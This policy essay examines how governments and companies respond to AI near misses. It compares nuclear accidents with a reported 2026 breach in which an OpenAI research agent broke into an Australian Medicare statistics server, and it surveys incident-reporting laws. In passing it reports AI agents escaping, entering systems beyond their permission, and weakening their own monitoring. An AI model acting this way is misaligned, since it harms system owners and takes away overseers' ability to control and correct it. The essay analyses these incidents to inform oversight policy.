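Yudkowsky and Soares also distrust governments' judgement. After COVID-19, governments did not ban the riskiest research on making viruses more dangerous, although scientists could not rule out a laboratory leak. Yudkowsky and Soares think a minor AI disaster could still lead to a ban on building AI far more capable than people, but only if people in government had prepared for such a ban. Their precedent is the American response to the attacks of 11 September 2001, when the United States overthrew the largely unrelated government of Iraq, as some American officials already wanted to do. One example of inaction and one of drastic action cannot show which is more likely after an AI disaster. Their claim that the most dangerous systems would give no warning also assumes that there will be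 no long stage in which AI can do serious damage but is still easy to stop.

Their last argument is that developers cannot learn from AI failures the way NASA learned from the Apollo 1 fire, which killed three astronauts in 1967. NASA's engineers understood every part of the spacecraft, whereas developers train AI systems without knowing in detail how they work internally. The investigations of 2026 only partly support this argument. Investigators established how OpenAI's agents had escaped and which of the company's practices had helped them do so, but OpenAI still could not explain why two agents weakened their own monitoring.

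Some campaigners for a pause in AI development also think the response depends on preparation, including by the public. In their view, people recognise a warning only if they already know what such an event would mean and what to do next. Suppose an AI system that runs hospital equipment kills patients in several cities. The first reports might blame a power cut or a faulty update, and the public might have lost interest by the time investigators found the cause. The political scientist John Kingdon argued more generally that policy changes when a pressing problem, a workable proposal and favourable politics coincide.

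The preparation argument is hard to disprove, because whenever governments ignore an event, a campaigner can say that people were not prepared enough. To test the argument, we would have to check what governments had ready before the event.

### Three Mile Island and Chernobyl

A comparison of nuclear accidents, ozone depletion and recent epidemics suggests that a shock is most likely to lead to an international agreement under five conditions:

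- An institution already exists that can bring countries together and draft a text.
- The cause is clear.
- The harm crosses borders.
- The main governments' political interests are compatible.
- A solution is ready to adopt.

The clearest contrast is between two nuclear accidents. On 28 March 1979, a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. The operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling, and part of the reactor core melted. Very little radiation escaped, though about 140,000 people left the area. American regulators tightened operator training and emergency planning, and the industry founded its own inspection body. No treaty followed, because the harm stayed within one country and its regulators could correct the faults.

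The accident at Three Mile Island followed a near miss. In September 1977 the same kind of valve stuck open at a similar plant in Ohio, and the operators made much the same mistake. The reactor was running at low power and suffered no damage. The presidential commission on Three Mile Island found that a senior engineer at the manufacturer had warned that the mistake could cause a serious accident under other circumstances, and had urged the company to send operators clear instructions. The company sent none in the 13 months between his memorandum and the accident.

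On 26 April 1986 a reactor exploded at Chernobyl in Soviet Ukraine, and wind carried radioactive material across much of Europe. The Soviet government admitted the accident only after workers at a Swedish plant detected the radiation two days later. On 26 September, members of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) adopted two treaties. One requires countries to warn others about a nuclear accident, and the other sets out how they can help each other. The Soviet Union was already a member of the agency, and its leaders were under pressure to be more open.

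The treaties' history supports part of this explanation. Experts could draft them within weeks because the IAEA had published voluntary guidelines on both subjects in 1984 and 1985. Those guidelines came after Three Mile Island, so that accident probably helped prepare the response to Chernobyl.

But the treaties were narrow. Countries have to notify others only when an accident releases, or is likely to release, radioactive material that could affect safety in another country. That duty would not have covered the near miss in Ohio. Countries did not agree on a treaty about the safety of the plants themselves until 1994, and that treaty relies on countries reviewing one another's reports rather than on penalties.

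Other cases fit the five conditions less well. Countries signed the Montreal Protocol, which limits chemicals that damage the ozone layer, in September 1987, before scientists had established that these chemicals caused the hole over Antarctica. A fully proven cause therefore does not seem necessary. The United States and the Soviet Union set up a direct communications link in June 1963 because the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 had frightened their leaders. The crisis was a near miss that caused little direct harm, and no international institution drafted the agreement.

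The comparison covers about half a dozen events, but five conditions that can each be present or absent make 32 combinations, so it cannot establish which conditions are necessary. It is also easier to say that governments' interests were compatible after they have signed a treaty. The list is a useful guide to which conditions might be missing, but not a reliable forecast.

### The Medicare breach

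The Australian case began in June 2026, when an internal OpenAI agent was researching medical spending. The agent lacked the usual safeguards of the company's public models. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the events from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the Australian government released in November. The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from a national health institute. Early on 19 June, Australian time, it broke into a statistics website for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and took public and non-public data.

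OpenAI later wrote that the agent had found a way to run commands on the server without an account or password. It had read parts of the server's program files and settings and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records, deleted anything or kept its access. The breach was an AI near miss because an agent with that much control over a health agency's server could have done more damage.

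It took three months for the news to reach the prime minister's office:

| Period | Length | What was happening |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 19 June to 12 August | 54 days | OpenAI had apparently not yet noticed the breach |
| 12 August to 10 September | 29 days | OpenAI had recorded the breach but had not told Australia |
| 10 to 19 September | 9 days | Services Australia, which runs Medicare, had OpenAI's email, but the prime minister's office and national cybersecurity officials did not know |

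OpenAI found the breach while reviewing billions of past training and evaluation runs. It then sent its warning to an inbox where members of the public report security flaws. Staff at Services Australia first saw the email the following afternoon and began checking the flaw only after the weekend.

OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told a parliamentary committee on 6 October that the company had wanted to establish more of the facts before telling anyone. According to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*, he said OpenAI had learned that it was better to give partial information early. He also agreed that Australia might never have discovered the breach if OpenAI had not reported it. He described the attack as "not super-sophisticated", which raises doubts about the website's defences.

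### What Australia decided

Two bodies advised the government. One was a committee of both main parties, which parliament had set up in August, before the government knew about the breach. On 12 October it sent early recommendations to the prime minister, Anthony Albanese. Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026) reports that the committee wanted independent experts placed inside leading AI companies to report safety findings and incidents. It also wanted companies to be allowed to train new models in Australia only if security agencies got early access to those models.

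The other was the government's own rapid review, which produced 18 recommendations. Albanese published them on 10 November and accepted them all. The third, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026), is that the government should "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting". The fourth is that it should explore ways to encourage timely reports of incidents and near misses, such as legal protection for developers who disclose them. The eighth suggests options for criminal law, including a "failure to prevent" offence for a company that did not take reasonable steps to prevent harm done by its model.

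The recommendations committed the government to very little, since it could accept them all and still decide against compulsory reports or a new crime. Albanese's announcement went further. Daily Excelsior's *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* reports that a new regulator would enforce standards for every frontier AI company operating in Australia, including a requirement to quickly report "misaligned behavior", meaning actions that conflict with the developers' intentions. Companies that broke the rules would face financial penalties, but the government had not said how large.

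None of this is law yet. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* reports that the government expected to give further details by the end of 2026 and introduce a bill in 2027. OpenAI has not faced prosecution. The federal police said they had received no formal report of a crime and saw no need for further action. It remains unclear whether the breach was illegal.

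The breach probably strengthened the plan and made incident reporting a larger part of it, but it did not create the plan. Albanese had announced in July that he would try to legislate national AI standards, and his government had set up an Office of AI to design them. This supports the argument that preparation matters, because Australia had officials and a legislative plan ready when OpenAI's email arrived.

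Some evidence also supports the prediction that governments will respond to AI accidents by wanting more AI. Tony Burke, the minister for cybersecurity, said Australia should use AI to find weaknesses before others did. The government still hoped to persuade AI companies to train their models in Australia, which it thought would give it more influence over them. Neither aim is foolish, and both show that a government can be angry about a near miss without wanting less AI.

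The evidence supports a duty to report more strongly than it supports the new offence. One case is enough to show that a company can know about a breach for a month without telling the victim, and a duty to report would place little burden on companies. It is harder to say whether OpenAI failed to take reasonable steps to prevent the breach, because the government has not published the review's findings. Albanese suggested this was for national security reasons. Services Australia, whose website the agent had entered, helped carry out the review. The defence minister, Richard Marles, said the report showed that Australia had "really good cybersecurity protections", but outsiders could not check whether he was right.

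### Laws and promises elsewhere

Several American states and the EU already require AI developers to report some incidents. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) explains why these rules may not cover what happened in 2026. California gives developers 15 days to report a "critical safety incident", or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. From the start of 2027, New York and Illinois will require reports within 72 hours, but their definitions of such incidents are essentially the same as California's. No AI breakout so far has clearly met the definition.

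California's definition depends mostly on harm. It includes a loss of control that causes death or injury, for example, but not one that hurts nobody. However, a developer must also report a model that deceives it to get around its controls or monitoring, even if nobody is hurt, provided the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The agents that weakened OpenAI's monitoring in October came closer to meeting this standard than the Medicare breach did, but it would be hard to prove that they had made a catastrophe more likely.

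The EU requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report "serious incidents" to its AI Office without undue delay. OpenAI reported the Hugging Face intrusion, but Fischer and Presta write that the office judged the report insufficient and opened an investigation. OpenAI may not have been obliged to report the intrusion, because the law defines a serious incident by its results, such as death, disruption of critical infrastructure or serious harm to property. The European Commission says cybersecurity breaches count too, but its guidance is not binding. The investigation could therefore help settle whether European law covers near misses.

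No federal law in the United States clearly requires companies to report such breakouts. The main federal law against hacking is also a poor fit, because prosecutors must prove that someone intended to enter a computer without permission. President Donald Trump's administration instead chose an agreement with the companies. On 29 September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord commits them to internal controls and outside audits, but courts cannot enforce it.

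Four days earlier, after a summit between Trump and the Chinese leader, Xi Jinping, the United States had announced a channel for the two countries to communicate about AI incidents. Like the Washington–Moscow link of 1963, it could help during an emergency without restricting what either country builds. The two governments planned another exchange by November.

| Measure | Legal force | What it asks for | Status at the end of November 2026 |
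| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| California's AI safety law | Binding | Reports of critical safety incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours in an emergency | In force |
| New York and Illinois laws | Binding | Reports of similar incidents within 72 hours | Take effect at the beginning of 2027 |
| EU AI Act | Binding | Reports of serious incidents without undue delay | In force, with OpenAI under investigation |
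| White House accord | Voluntary | Internal controls and outside audits | Signed |
| US–China incident channel | Political agreement | Communication between the two governments | Announced in September |
| Australian standards | Binding if parliament passes them | Rapid notice of incidents, security controls and independent testing | Bill planned for 2027 |

International action has been limited to statements and channels of communication. The Straits Times' *OpenAI Australia data breach reinforces PM Albanese’s AI safeguards push* (2026) reports that on 21 September Australia joined more than 20 other countries in backing a call, initiated by the leaders of Finland and Norway, to control the most advanced models. The Australian government used the breach to argue for taking part.

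The five conditions help explain why there was no treaty. The agents' activity crossed borders, and OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations around the world about incidents involving its agents. But the harm was small, and no international body for AI has the IAEA's experience or membership. The United States and China are also competing to develop AI. The cause of the Medicare breach was clear only because OpenAI admitted it, whereas Sweden could detect Chernobyl's radiation for itself.

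A duty to notify other countries is the solution closest to ready, as it was in 1986. Governments could agree to this duty without first deciding how to control advanced AI. Still, the lack of a treaty is weak evidence for the five conditions, because most alarming events do not lead to one.

### Which near misses should companies report?

If companies had to report only harm, officials would miss most of the evidence that near misses provide, but requiring them to report every instance of misbehaviour could produce too many reports. If one agent run in a million involved something a company had to report, a billion runs would produce 1,000 reports, and officials could easily overlook the few that mattered. The Australian review's phrase "misaligned behaviour or agentic cyber incidents" could cover anything from an agent ignoring a formatting instruction to one attacking a hospital.

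A reasonable rule would be for companies to report quickly any case in which an agent entered someone else's system or weakened the controls on itself, and to send regular totals for the rest. The Medicare breach and the October monitoring incidents would both qualify for quick reporting, even though neither caused serious harm.

Regulators also need a higher threshold for declaring an emergency. The Medicare breach clearly met only one of the conditions that Gomez and colleagues set for raising an early alarm. No single organisation could see both the danger and its effects, because OpenAI had the agent's records and Services Australia had the server. That was a good reason for the two to talk promptly, but not a good reason to declare an international emergency.

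Most of the delay in reporting the Medicare breach came before OpenAI noticed it, so a short reporting deadline would have had a limited effect. If OpenAI discovered the breach on 12 August, a 15-day limit would have required a report by 27 August, two weeks before the company sent one, and a 72-hour limit would have required one by 15 August. Under either limit, the report would still have arrived about two months after the breach.

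Deadlines that start at discovery can also give companies a reason not to look. The week before the Australian hearing, OpenAI said it was spending more than $500,000 a day to search its old records for incidents. A company that expected each discovery to bring a fine might search less thoroughly. Regulators could reduce this problem by requiring companies to monitor their agents and keep the records, and by checking that they do. The independent experts the Australian committee wants inside companies could help, since they might learn of incidents without relying on the company to disclose them.

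Two of the Australian review's proposals could work against each other. Legal protection for disclosures would encourage companies to report near misses, while a "failure to prevent" offence would make it riskier to admit them. The proposals are compatible if the law protects honest, prompt reports and punishes companies for hiding incidents or ignoring known dangers. American aviation rules similarly waive penalties for unintentional mistakes but not for crimes. The review compared its proposed protection to Australia's existing "limited use" rules, which restrict how the government can use information that companies volunteer about cyberattacks. It did not settle how such protection would apply to a company under criminal investigation.

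Companies currently choose whom to tell and when. Fischer and Presta report that Google's Gemini hacked three companies during an outside laboratory's test, and that Google told the public nearly two months later, after the Wall Street Journal asked about it. The first notice should go to whoever owns the affected system, because they can repair it. But OpenAI's email took nine days to reach Australia's senior officials, which suggests that a regulator needs a copy too, sent to an office where someone is expected to act on it. The regulator could then compare reports from several companies and warn others about a shared weakness, as NASA does for airlines.

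### Military AI

The armed forces have their own investigators and can change doctrine without a new law, but no official inquiry from 2025 or 2026 is publicly known to have examined a military AI failure and led to a change in doctrine. The Patriot shootdowns of 2003 remain the closest well-documented case, although the Patriot was an older kind of automated system.

Governments may have kept relevant failures or inquiries secret. It can also be hard to separate an AI system's mistake from bad intelligence or a commander's decision, particularly when the system only recommends targets. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether armed forces have had few serious AI failures, learned from them privately, or carried on as before.
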